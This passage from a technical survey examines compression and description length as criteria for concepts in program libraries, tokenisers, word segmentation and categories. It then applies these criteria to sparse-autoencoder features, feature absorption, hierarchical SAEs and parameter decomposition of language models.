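Selecting by compression does not guarantee a useful library either. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) describes a system that applies it to 200 recorded robot episodes. The system learned three abstractions from the language of the tasks, which together saved 1,211 nats (about 1,750 bits). The best one matched the template "pick up X, place in basket" and accounted for over half of the saving. The system learned no abstractions from the robot's movements at any of the five thresholds the researchers tried. A person would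 recognise the template as a concept, but it captures how the instructions are worded, whereas a useful library for a robot would have captured movements.

### When a new concept slows the search

Adding functions to a library can slow a search even if they shorten the solution. Suppose a search tries every program built from 10 functions, and the solution is six functions long. There are 10⁶, or one million, programs of that length. Adding ten functions that each combine several old ones may shorten the solution to five functions, but there are now 20⁵, or 3.2 million, programs of that length, so the search takes about three times as long. If a task needs none of the new functions, its solution is still six functions long, and there are now 20⁶, or 64 million, programs of that length. Grand and colleagues note that leaving out a key function can make tasks unsolvable, and that including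 unnecessary ones can make the search hopeless.

In the 1980s, Steven Minton studied planning programs that learned rules from experience and could become slower as they learned. He called this the utility problem. A rule is worth keeping only if the search time it saves, multiplied by how often it applies, exceeds the time spent checking whether it applies.

Counting in bits partly solves this problem. If all functions are equally likely, the six-function solution takes 6 × log2 10 = 19.9 bits with the small library, while the five-function solution takes 5 × log2 20 = 21.6 bits with the large one, so the shorter program has the higher bit count. Bits also limit how long a search can take. At most 2^L programs can have a probability of 2^−L or higher, because probabilities add up to at most one. A search that tries the most probable programs first therefore finds an L-bit solution within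 2^L attempts, and every bit saved halves that limit. A count of syntax-tree nodes does not limit the search in this way because, like the edge counts of Siyari and colleagues, it ignores how many entries there are to choose from.

The argument assumes that the new tasks resemble the solved ones and that every attempt takes equally long. If some concepts take longer than others to check for whether they apply, as Minton's rules did, the bit count doesn't reflect the difference. The argument also has little bearing on language models, which don't work through programs in order and can do worse with a library that makes every solution shorter, as LILO's tests showed.

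### Tokenisers as a large natural test

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser usually splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of words and word fragments. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. The vocabulary is thus a set of chunks chosen largely for compression, and training a language model with it tests how useful those chunks are. Researchers usually measure compression by the number of tokens needed for a text. This count leaves out the definitions of the tokens and, as with Supertoken, the extra bits that a larger vocabulary requires.

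*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) summarises two conflicting studies from 2024. Goldman and colleagues found that better compression went with better performance, while Schmidt and colleagues found no relationship. Differences in design explain much of the conflict. Goldman and colleagues varied how much text the tokeniser learned its vocabulary from. A tokeniser trained on little text compresses badly, but its tokens may also suit the language badly in other ways, and either fault could hurt the model. Schmidt and colleagues varied separate parts of the tokeniser, and one of their versions splits text into the fewest tokens its vocabulary allows. This comes closer to changing compression alone, so their result is better evidence on whether compression itself helps, although they tested only English.

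*Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) extends the question to languages in which a word can take many forms. The correlation between the number of tokens and average performance was only 0.135 (p = 0.594). Those figures imply about 18 data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A larger comparison from October 2026, *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, reaches the conclusion in its title. It covers 29 measures of tokenisers, 27 of them from earlier work, on models whose settings differ only in tokeniser and vocabulary size.

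A curved relationship could explain much of this. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), performance improved with compression up to an optimum and then got worse. A study will then find a positive correlation, a negative one or none, depending on where its tokenisers lie relative to the optimum. Tokenisers usually compress rarer languages less than would be ideal, so studies of many languages tend to find that more compression helps. These studies are also confounded, because a language with more training text gets both better compression and a better model.

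The same paper cites a 2025 study in which models performed better on tasks as their tokenisers compressed text more, even though their predictions, measured in bits per byte, got worse. Bits per byte is also a measure of compression, so the two measures disagreed, and task performance improved with the cruder one. Using fewer tokens certainly reduces the compute needed to train and run a model, because the model has less to process.

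### Word boundaries

Agreement with people is easiest to test on words, because writers mark the boundaries with spaces. De Marcken removed the spaces and punctuation from the Brown corpus and learned a lexicon by minimising the complete description length, which came to 2.33 bits per character. He did the same with four million characters of Chinese news, using a program with a 50,000-word dictionary to supply the reference word boundaries. The learned units matched 90.5% of the English words and 96.9% of the Chinese words at their positions in the text. Units cut across only 1.7% of the English words and 1.3% of the Chinese words. For example, "infiltrated with neutrophils" was split into "infiltra", "tedwith" and "neutrophils".

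A word counted as found if it appeared at any level of the hierarchy. In one sentence, the top level contained "forthepurposeof" and "theunitedstatesofamerica", but every word in them counted as found because each appeared separately lower down. This scoring is less generous than it sounds, because the units of a hierarchy cannot overlap and it can contain only a small share of all possible strings. But most of its units are not words, so the proportion of units that match words is much lower than the proportion of words found. De Marcken reasonably objects that real units of other sizes, such as the "ing" in "founding", get no credit.

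In *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation*, Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2009) tested what happens when a program has to choose a single level. They used 9,790 utterances spoken to small children, written as sounds without word boundaries. Their measure is the negative log probability of the divided text. It includes the sounds of each new word the first time it occurs, so it works like a description length that includes the lexicon. They also scored the same text with two earlier models, by Venkataraman and by Brent. The table gives the scores in thousands, where lower is better.

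| Model used for scoring | True words | Whole utterances undivided | Words found by Brent's program | Frequent phrases merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkataraman | 204.5 | 90.9 | 210.7 | 183.0 |
| Brent | 208.2 | 321.7 | 217.0 | 189.8 |
| Goldwater and colleagues | 222.4 | 393.6 | 231.2 | 200.6 |

All three models score merged phrases such as "what's that" and "do you" better than the true words. Venkataraman's model has no penalty for the size of the lexicon, and it scores best when every utterance is a single word. Brent's program had matched the true words better than the new one did, with an F-score of 68 against 54. (The F-score combines the share of proposed words that are right with the share of true words found, and 100 is perfect.) But the table shows that it did so because it failed to find the solution that scores best under its own model. A better search would have found a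 shorter description whose words matched the true ones less well.

The merging follows from the assumption that words are independent. "That" makes up 2.4% of all words in the corpus but 46% of the words after "what's". A code that ignores context needs about 5.9 bits for "what's" and 5.4 for "that" every time, but only about 7.0 bits for the single word "what'sthat". The pair occurs 263 times, so merging it saves over 1,100 bits, far more than it takes to spell out the new word once.

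Goldwater and colleagues confirmed the cause in two ways. First, they shuffled the words of the corpus, which removes the dependence between neighbouring words, and the F-score rose from 54 to 96. Second, they gave the program the list of true words and made every other string about 100,000 times less probable. Even so, 21% of the words it proposed were merged phrases, because the penalty applies only the first time an unlikely word occurs.

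In the original study, a model in which each word depends on the one before it raised the F-score by 18 points, to 72. Hu and Guo (2025) rebuilt both versions in *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation* and also found that the one with context did better. The 18-point gain came with an improvement of only 0.6% in the average score of the solutions, so a small difference in description length can go with a large difference in agreement. The size of a compression gain is therefore a poor guide to how human-like the concepts are.

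De Marcken's code also treats words as independent, and his lexicon also merges words into phrases. His results look much better because he kept the parts of each phrase and counted them. The two studies suggest that compression finds the units people use but does not identify which level of the hierarchy people would call a word. Children are not sure of the level either, and researchers have heard them treat some of the merged phrases, including "thank you" and "look at this", as single units.

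### Categories

Agreement with human categories also depends on the level of the hierarchy. Two results favour compression. The Cruncher grouped animals into nearly zoological classes, and *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* reports that a method based on DreamCoder's rediscovered Roger Schank's event semantics, a short list of basic actions he had worked out by hand to represent the meaning of sentences. Both results depend on how the researchers first described the animals or events.

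Shani and colleagues (2025) found that language models compressed categories more than people do, based on a measure that combined the information a category keeps about its members with how much the members differ from each other. This does not necessarily count against the human categories, because people use them for many purposes, and the best level of detail varies with the purpose.

In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) tested how the usefulness of a representation changes with its level of detail. They trained a neural network to represent pictures of clothes by a limited set of prototypes, then gradually increased a penalty that made it use fewer. The compression is lossy, and they tracked it by the network's error in reconstructing the pictures. At each stage they used the prototypes for a new task, sorting the pictures into tops,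 shoes and other items, with one labelled example of each group.

Accuracy rose as the prototypes became fewer, because one example could stand for more pictures. It peaked at about 70% and then fell. By then the network had merged shirts, coats and dresses into one prototype, but the task counted dresses as "other". The merger saved bits whatever the task, and it would have done no harm in a task that separated clothes from shoes. With many labelled examples, the level mattered much less, since any sufficiently detailed representation did about equally well.

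The researchers then described new tasks to people and showed them pictures of the prototypes at several levels of detail. The participants were able to pick a level that suited the task. A compression score doesn't depend on the task, so it can't be used to choose a level that suits each one.

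## Scoring the features found in a network's activations

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. GPT-2 small produces 768 per token at each layer. A single number seldom corresponds to a single concept. The usual explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has numbers by using directions in the 768-dimensional space that overlap slightly, one for each concept. Nobody has a list of these concepts to check against, so researchers need a program that finds candidates without labels and a way to judge them.

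The most common program for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a dictionary of D features, usually many thousands, and each feature has its own direction, a list of 768 numbers. For every token, an encoder gives each feature a strength and sets nearly all the strengths to zero. A decoder then multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

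Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations x, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping few features active, either by penalizing their strengths or by keeping only the k strongest. L0 is the average number of active features per token. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list examples such as "Byzantine Empire" and, from speeches in Congress, complaints about inaction.

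### An activation as a message

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gave the first full account of an SAE as a code. The sender transmits the active features and their strengths for every token, then the decoder, which the receiver uses to rebuild the activations. In this code, the feature directions are the definitions, the feature numbers are the pointers, and the strengths work like fillers. The exceptions would be the differences between the activations x and their reconstructions x̂, but the sender leaves them out, so the code is lossy. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore compare only SAEs with about the same reconstruction error and choose the one with the shortest description.

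If each strength takes B bits, the description of one token takes at most about

L0 (B + log2 D)

bits, because every active feature needs a strength and a pointer to one of D entries. A larger dictionary usually allows a smaller L0, but it also makes each pointer longer. Minimising L0 alone would lead to a dictionary with one entry for every possible input. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a published SAE for GPT-2 with this extreme and with the raw activations, at 7 bits per number. The one-entry code has to cover every sequence of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257.

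| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + log2 25,000) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible input | 1 × (7 + 128 × log2 50,257) | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last code because it multiplies the 7 bits by the length of the pointer instead of adding them, as the formula does. With the correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but the one-entry code is only 1.4 times as long, not ten times.

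The SAE's lead over the raw activations is also smaller than it looks. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the comparison is slightly unfair, since the SAE keeps only 93% of the variance in the activations. If a code for the raw activations may also lose 7%, a standard result of information theory shows that the best one takes at most ½ log2(1/0.07), or 1.9 bits per number, which is about 1,470 bits per token. The SAE's code can be shortened too, because the order of the active features carries no information, as with the links of a network. Naming a set of 65 features out of 25,000 takes about 650 bits instead of 950, which brings the SAE to about 1,100 bits per token. On these rough estimates, the SAE saves some 370 bits per token, compared with the difference of almost 4,000 in the table.

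None of these figures includes the bits needed to store the dictionary. At 7 bits a weight, 25,000 directions of 768 numbers take about 134 million bits. With the savings in the table, the SAE saves that many bits after about 34,000 tokens, and with the smaller savings after about 360,000. Researchers commonly train SAEs on a hundred million tokens or more, so leaving out the dictionary hardly affects this comparison.

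Counting the bits needed to define the dictionary matters much more for the one-entry code. A fixed set of a billion activations needs only a billion entries, so a pointer takes 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE uses. The code is bad because each entry takes another 5,376 bits to define. A score that leaves out the dictionary therefore cannot detect memorisation, unless someone computes it on new data.

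### Choosing the size and shape of features

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many sizes directly on the images, kept those with the same error on test images, and calculated the description length from the entropy of the strengths, rounded to about 5 bits each. The narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits and used most of their bits for strengths. The very wide SAEs learned features that looked like whole digits from the data set and needed many bits for pointers. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

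This result is encouraging, since a person would probably choose strokes too. But the researchers judged the features by eye, on one simple data set, and again left the dictionary out of the bit count. At 5 bits a weight, a dictionary of 1,000 features of 784 pixels each would add about 65 bits per image across the 60,000 training images, so counting it would favour a somewhat smaller dictionary.

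*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to choose the shape of a feature as well. An SAE feature is a single direction, so it can vary only in strength, but some concepts vary in other ways. Curves in an image, for example, differ in orientation. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, an SAE uses many features to cover the orientations, each for a narrow range of angles. The paper groups directions into blocks of b dimensions, and a single block covered every orientation.

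Their code counts everything that the GPT-2 comparison left out:

L(x) = log2 (G choose k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

The first term encodes which k of the G blocks are active, ignoring their order. The second encodes the position inside each block, and the third encodes what the blocks leave unexplained, up to a permitted error. The fourth spreads the dictionary's description length over N tokens.

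Fel and colleagues set the permitted error by degrading the activations of the image model DINOv3 until its performance dropped. The model recognised objects and divided images into regions almost as well with only 80% of the variance remaining, but it needed 90% to estimate depth. A lossy score therefore depends on the choice of task, which compression was supposed to make unnecessary.

With the main type of block, block sizes b between 2 and 4 gave the shortest descriptions, and single directions did worse at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. Blocks that could have 16 dimensions used about three on average. Blocks do better partly because one pointer to a block replaces several separate pointers. Naming 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while naming 48 single features out of 24,576 takes about 497. However, each comparison keeps the number of blocks and the number of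 active blocks fixed, so the SAE has only a third as many directions as a code with three-dimensional blocks. A larger SAE might close part of the gap. With another type of block, the best size was sometimes a single direction.

Both groups used description length to choose among finished models. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested training models to minimise it directly. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) does something close to this by minimising an estimate of the entropy of its features, which are either on or off. These features need no bits to record their strength, but a continuous quantity such as a colour value has to be spread over several of them, which is the opposite of what blocks do. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the entropy of SAE activations to estimate how many features a network effectively represents.

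### Can features be understood one at a time?

A short description may still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, which says that the explanation of several active features should be the explanations of the individual features combined. 25,000 features form over 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to study how each pair interacts. An SAE's decoder meets the requirement in form because it adds up the features' directions. Trees of features also qualify if people can understand each tree as a unit.

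Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that the code lengths of the features add up too. A feature that is on with probability p then takes

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p)

bits per token, leaving strengths aside. This is a stronger assumption than the one about explanations. People can understand "red" and "triangle" separately even if most triangles in the data are red, but a code that treats the two as unrelated wastes bits. Treating words as independent led the program of Goldwater and colleagues to merge "what's" and "that" into one word. Features can merge for the same reason.

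The effect of such merging on description length depends on how often two concepts occur together. Suppose that A and B each occur in 20% of activations, independently, so that both occur in 4%. Two features, one for each concept, take 2 × H(0.2) = 1.444 bits. An SAE could also learn three features that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. These take 2 × H(0.16) + H(0.04) = 1.511 bits, so they are worse by description length even though they are sparser, with an L0 of 0.36 instead of 0.40.

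Now suppose A and B occur together in 10% of activations. The three features take 3 × H(0.1) = 1.407 bits, and description length favours them as well. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose this rule for feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one feature with several more specific ones. Sparsity always favours such a split, but description length favours it only if the combination is common enough.

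Some splits draw a useful distinction, while others are wasteful, such as the split into dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023. The rule gives a definite answer in each case, but it is too lenient because it leaves out the bits needed to describe the third feature's direction. The direction takes 5,376 bits and the split saves 0.037 bits per token, so the split shortens the total description only after about 146,000 tokens.

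### Animals and birds

In the next example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, one concept includes the other. Every bird is an animal, so "animal" is on whenever "bird" is. Suppose 20% of activations involve an animal and 10% a bird. There are at least four ways to encode this:

| Code | Bits per token | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", encoded separately | 1.191 | 0.3 |
| "Other animal" and "bird", encoded separately | 0.938 | 0.2 |
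| "Animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.922 | 0.3 |
| One choice among "bird", "other animal" and "neither" | 0.922 | 0.2 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the second and third codes. The third is a hierarchy with length H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.5), because the sender needs a bit for "bird" only in the 20% of cases with an animal. They prove that the hierarchy always takes fewer bits than the second code's two exclusive features, although its L0 is higher. Their formula for that L0 mistakenly adds 0.5, the share of animals that are birds, instead of 0.1, the share of activations that are birds. They see the saving in bits as a reason to build hierarchical SAEs, which sparsity alone would never favour.

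But the last code has no hierarchy and takes exactly as many bits, because both codes describe the same three outcomes with the same probabilities. Even an unnatural hierarchy does equally well. The sender can first say whether there is a bird and, if not, whether there is another animal, which takes H(0.1) + 0.9 × H(1/9) = 0.922 bits.

The saving of 0.016 bits therefore comes from dropping the assumption that the features are independent, not from the fact that birds are animals. Any code that allows for the dependence saves the same amount. Here, description length can show that two features are related, but not which of them includes the other.

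A hierarchy could still save bits in the definitions, as it did when the sender described a penguin as a bird with one attribute changed. The direction for "bird" might differ only slightly from the direction for "animal", and a small difference takes fewer bits to encode at a given precision. The calculation leaves out the dictionary, so it does not count this saving.

### When a general feature goes silent

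The arrangement in the table's second code causes trouble in real SAEs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines features for the first letters of words. In an SAE with about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, feature 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" feature 1085 is active instead. Feature 1085 is active only on variants of "short", and its direction contains a component of "starts with S".

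The researchers then asked the model for the first letters of words and switched off its SAE features one at a time. For "short", switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from this feature, switching it off made little difference. The specific feature had taken on the role of the general "starts with S" feature, an effect they call feature absorption.

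Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on toy data whose true features they knew. One feature was active in 25% of cases and three others in 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them exactly. They then made one of the rare features occur only with the common one. The correct dictionary then has an L0 of 0.40. If the SAE's latent for the common feature is instead inactive whenever this rare feature is active, and the rare feature's latent has a direction that includes both, the reconstruction stays perfect and L0 falls to 0.35. The SAE learned this second arrangement.

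Absorption is worse for interpretability than ordinary splitting because the general feature still looks right. Someone who reads the examples that activate feature 6510 most strongly will conclude that it detects an initial S and will not see the exceptions. Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters if anyone relies on a single feature to detect bias or deception.

To measure absorption, they first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a token's first letter from the raw activations. A token counts as absorbed if the probe is right, the main features for the letter do not activate, and one other feature clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe gets right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider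 and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher, since the measure misses cases in which several features absorb the letter together or the main feature activates only weakly.

Counting bits instead of active features doesn't remove the incentive for absorption if each feature is encoded separately. In the table, the desired arrangement, in which "animal" stays on for birds, takes 1.191 bits, while the absorbed one takes 0.938. Turning the general concept off for birds always saves bits as long as that concept occurs less than half the time. Only a code that accounts for the link between the two concepts avoids this.

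A strong sparsity penalty can also have the opposite effect and leave only the general feature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens. Suppose k specific concepts from one family are active at once, say several kinds of fruit, and each active feature adds a penalty λ. Using all k specific features costs kλ and leaves no error. Using one feature for the whole family costs λ, plus an error of α² for each specific concept it ignores. The general feature alone is cheaper when λ + kα² < kλ, which means

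λ > α² k/(k − 1).

On synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the concepts that disappear are the specific ones.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove more generally that requiring each feature to represent only one concept can never improve the best achievable combination of L0 and error, and often makes it worse. Suppose an SAE has room for two features but the data contain three concepts, A, B and C. Replacing a feature for B with one for "A and B" reduces the error when the two occur together and increases it when B occurs without A. The net effect depends on how often each case occurs, so two uncorrelated concepts can end up in one feature if both are common. The exact formulas assume that concepts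 are perpendicular and either on or off, but the basic tradeoff does not depend on these assumptions.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) questions whether absorption reflects a hierarchy. It reports that none of the 7,067 absorbing features in 31 SAEs was active only where the general feature was active. This is to be expected, because a feature counts as absorbing only if it is active where the general one is inactive. A more informative example comes from one SAE in which a feature for "st" replaced the feature for "s" on some tokens. The "s" feature was itself imprecise, since only 76% of the tokens it responded to started with S. Each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1% of the missed tokens. Absorption in these SAEs looks more like many small overlaps between imperfect features than like one clean exception for each word.

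### SAEs that are trained to form a hierarchy

If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains one dictionary as a set of nested dictionaries. In the main experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, the five nested dictionaries contain the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each is trained to reconstruct the activations on its own, and the total loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

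As a result, the loss can rise when a general "starts with S" feature in the smallest dictionary is inactive on the word "short". The specific feature that would replace it may belong only to a larger dictionary, in which case the smallest one reconstructs the word badly. General features therefore tend to be in the smaller dictionaries and stay active, while the features added in larger ones provide detail.

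| At an L0 of 40 | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE was also clearly better at isolating single concepts, for example when the researchers removed information about gender from a classifier of professions, but it took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE's feature for female words did not activate on the name "Lily", because "Lily" had its own feature. The Matryoshka SAE also had features for single names, but its general feature for female words had no such gaps.

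Description length would rank these two SAEs the other way round, giving the one with better concepts the longer description. They have the same number of features and the same L0, so the bound L0(B + log2 D) is the same for both, but the Matryoshka SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 28% for the other. If the code also sends the unexplained remainder, the Matryoshka SAE needs roughly 0.05 more bits for each of the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma-2-2B activation, or about 115 more bits per token. A code in which the specific features depend on the general ones might save some of these bits, but the standard formula doesn't include such dependencies.

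Other designs build the links into the SAE. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a small top-level SAE detects general concepts, and each concept has its own smaller autoencoder for the details. Only a few of these smaller autoencoders run for each input, which also saves computing time. The third code in the animal table has the same structure, since the sender mentions birds only if there is an animal. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead changes the encoder to use matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over.

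A specific feature that is active only when a general one is active is not necessarily a special case of it, since the two may just occur in the same texts. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) therefore also require the two features to be linked in the reconstruction. Their SAE found more such pairs than earlier designs and performed about as well as the best of them on several standard tests.

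*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same features when someone repeats the training or changes the sparsity. A hierarchy that differs from run to run is at best one of several equally good descriptions of the network. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains splitting and absorption as consequences of the training objective, and calls for tools that separate what the SAE imposes from what the network contains. The ordering in a hierarchical SAE may also come from the objective, because an objective that rewards general features first will produce some ordering whether or not the network uses one.

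The tests used to compare SAEs may be unreliable. Mencattini and colleagues reasoned that a good measure of mixed features should improve as the limits on L0 and error are relaxed. They checked nine common measures on published SAEs for Gemma, comparing pairs in which one SAE had both a lower L0 and a lower error. For one type of SAE, having a language model explain and score each feature went in the wrong direction in 89% of the pairs. The absorption rate did about as well as chance. Only two measures agreed with the prediction, both weakly: sparse probing, which tests how well a few features predict a given concept, and the measure of splitting.

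This is a reason for caution, but it does not discredit the measures, because the theorem concerns the best SAE possible within given limits, and trained SAEs may not be the best. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the theorem would not prove a measure right either.

### Equal scores, different information

An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a concept than the original activations do. Peng, Movva and colleagues use this to explain why SAEs have done poorly at detecting concepts that researchers specify in advance. In a study of 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did not beat classifiers trained on the raw activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody had thought of, such as what makes people click on a headline. That work has no target to test against, which makes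 a general score such as description length attractive. But such a score measures how much the reconstruction loses without identifying what is lost.

Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions of the same data can have equal squared error and equal sparsity (L0) while each preserves some readable piece of information better than the other. The proof needs only two numbers. One reconstruction gets the first number wrong, and the other gets the second wrong by the same amount. A readout, which is a simple linear predictor fitted to the reconstruction, then perfectly predicts whichever number that reconstruction got right.

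Deshpande turned this into a training method. For a batch of activations, the method fits readouts for random targets, once to the original activations and once to the reconstruction, and measures how far their predictions differ. It adds this difference, the readout distortion, to the usual error. (The "decoder" in the paper's title refers to these readouts, not to the part of the SAE that rebuilds the activations.)

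He trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 features and about 31 active per token. The SAEs in each pair differed only in their training objective. On new text, the new objective reduced readout distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% and reconstruction error very slightly. At 7 bits per strength, both SAEs in each pair take about 650 bits per token. A score based on pointers, strengths and error would therefore be practically equal for both, although the SAE trained with the new objective preserves noticeably more readable information.

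The new SAE did clearly better on 67% to 69% of the random targets and the ordinary SAE on 9% to 10%, with little difference on the rest. These targets are arbitrary patterns over tokens, so the results don't show whether the information is about anything a person would recognise.

Deshpande also replaced GPT-2's original activations with the reconstructions. On ordinary text, the new SAEs disturbed the model's predictions slightly less than the ordinary SAEs did. On a standard test in which the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence received something, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs. Deshpande's readouts are fitted afresh to each reconstruction, but GPT-2's later layers are fixed, so information that a new readout can recover may still be in a form the model cannot use.

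The features themselves did not become clearer concepts either. Deshpande trained a pair of SAEs on another language model, Pythia-160M, and tried to detect 60 families of concepts using only five features at a time. The new SAE scored slightly worse than the other, by 0.004 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One pair is not enough to show that the new SAE is worse in general, but there is no sign that preserving more readable information concentrates each concept in fewer features.

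## Describing a network's parameters and computation briefly

A network's activations are the intermediate results of its computation, and its weights determine how each layer turns one set of results into the next. An SAE describes only the activations, so it could give the same description to two networks that compute the same activations in different ways. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for a short description of the weights. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits the weights into many small parts and estimates which few the network needs at each token.

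### Four requirements for the parts

A layer stores its weights in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. The method writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of a second direction to the output. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but a rank-one matrix of that size can be described with 1,536 numbers, 768 for each direction.

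Training pushes the parts towards four requirements:

1. They add up to the original weights. A remainder term takes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token, from 0 to 1.
3. Anyone can remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
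4. Each part is simple.

The condition about removal rules out short descriptions that don't explain how the network works. Suppose someone makes up one component for each training text, with whatever weights give the right output for that text, and then adds one more so that all the components sum to the network's weights. Only one component is needed per text, but the result is just a lookup table. It fails the condition because leaving on the components for other texts makes the output wrong. There are too many combinations of removed components to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues train on random combinations and on harmful ones found by an optimiser.

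### A four-layer language model in parts

Researchers applied the method to 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were used, and the model needed about 205 of them per token. Specifying which 205 of the 9,972 are needed takes about 1,440 bits. Many of the subcomponents have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another responds to words for positions in time.

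The description is far from exact. The original model has a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 2.71. The error is 2.72 with all subcomponents switched on, but 2.94 with only the needed ones, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The removal requirement is also only partly met. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents to remove, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so removing some combinations severely damages the output.

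Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network may contain many unused circuits that each add a little positive or negative noise. An adversary can remove only the circuits that add negative noise, and the remaining positive noise then adds up. The researchers have not settled how much robustness is enough.

A comparison with transcoders, dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, is good evidence for the approach. Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output raised the error by as little as 0.18 when each one received the original activations, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the subcomponents. But when each of these transcoders received the activations that the earlier ones had produced, the error rose by about 3, while the subcomponents did as well as before. The transcoders had learned to work together only when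 given the original activations, rather than to reproduce what each layer does.

Because the parts are weights, one can also edit them. The researchers changed one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons with an "o". A conventional method that trains a small change to the weights caused more side effects on other text than the hand edit when it had ten examples, but fewer when it had 947. The researchers chose this task because it seemed to involve few subcomponents, so the result shows only that such edits are possible.

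Varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the baseline hardly changed how many the method used, whereas transcoders used more as their dictionaries grew. The subcomponents themselves were less consistent across runs with different random starts. Their best-matching directions had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and untrained directions score 0.13. Transcoders trained to match each layer's output scored 0.6 to 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

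### Why frequent use costs bits

A rank-one subcomponent is not necessarily simple, because two unrelated circuits that write in the same output direction add up to a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical network in which 64 circuits would fit into eight such subcomponents. Only one circuit is active at a time, so separating them would not reduce the number of parts needed per input. They therefore add a penalty of roughly n log2 n for a subcomponent that the network needs n times. The penalty is about 9,970 for one subcomponent with 1,000 uses, but about 8,970 in total for two subcomponents with 500 uses each.

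Their reasoning starts from the precision with which a sender has to state the weights:

1. Stating each number with b bits of precision leaves a rounding error proportional to 2^−b.
2. The error does harm only at the n places where the network needs the subcomponent.
3. For small errors, the harm at each place is proportional to some power m of the error, so the total harm is proportional to n × 2^−mb.
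4. To keep the total below a fixed limit, b has to be at least (1/m) log2 n plus a constant.

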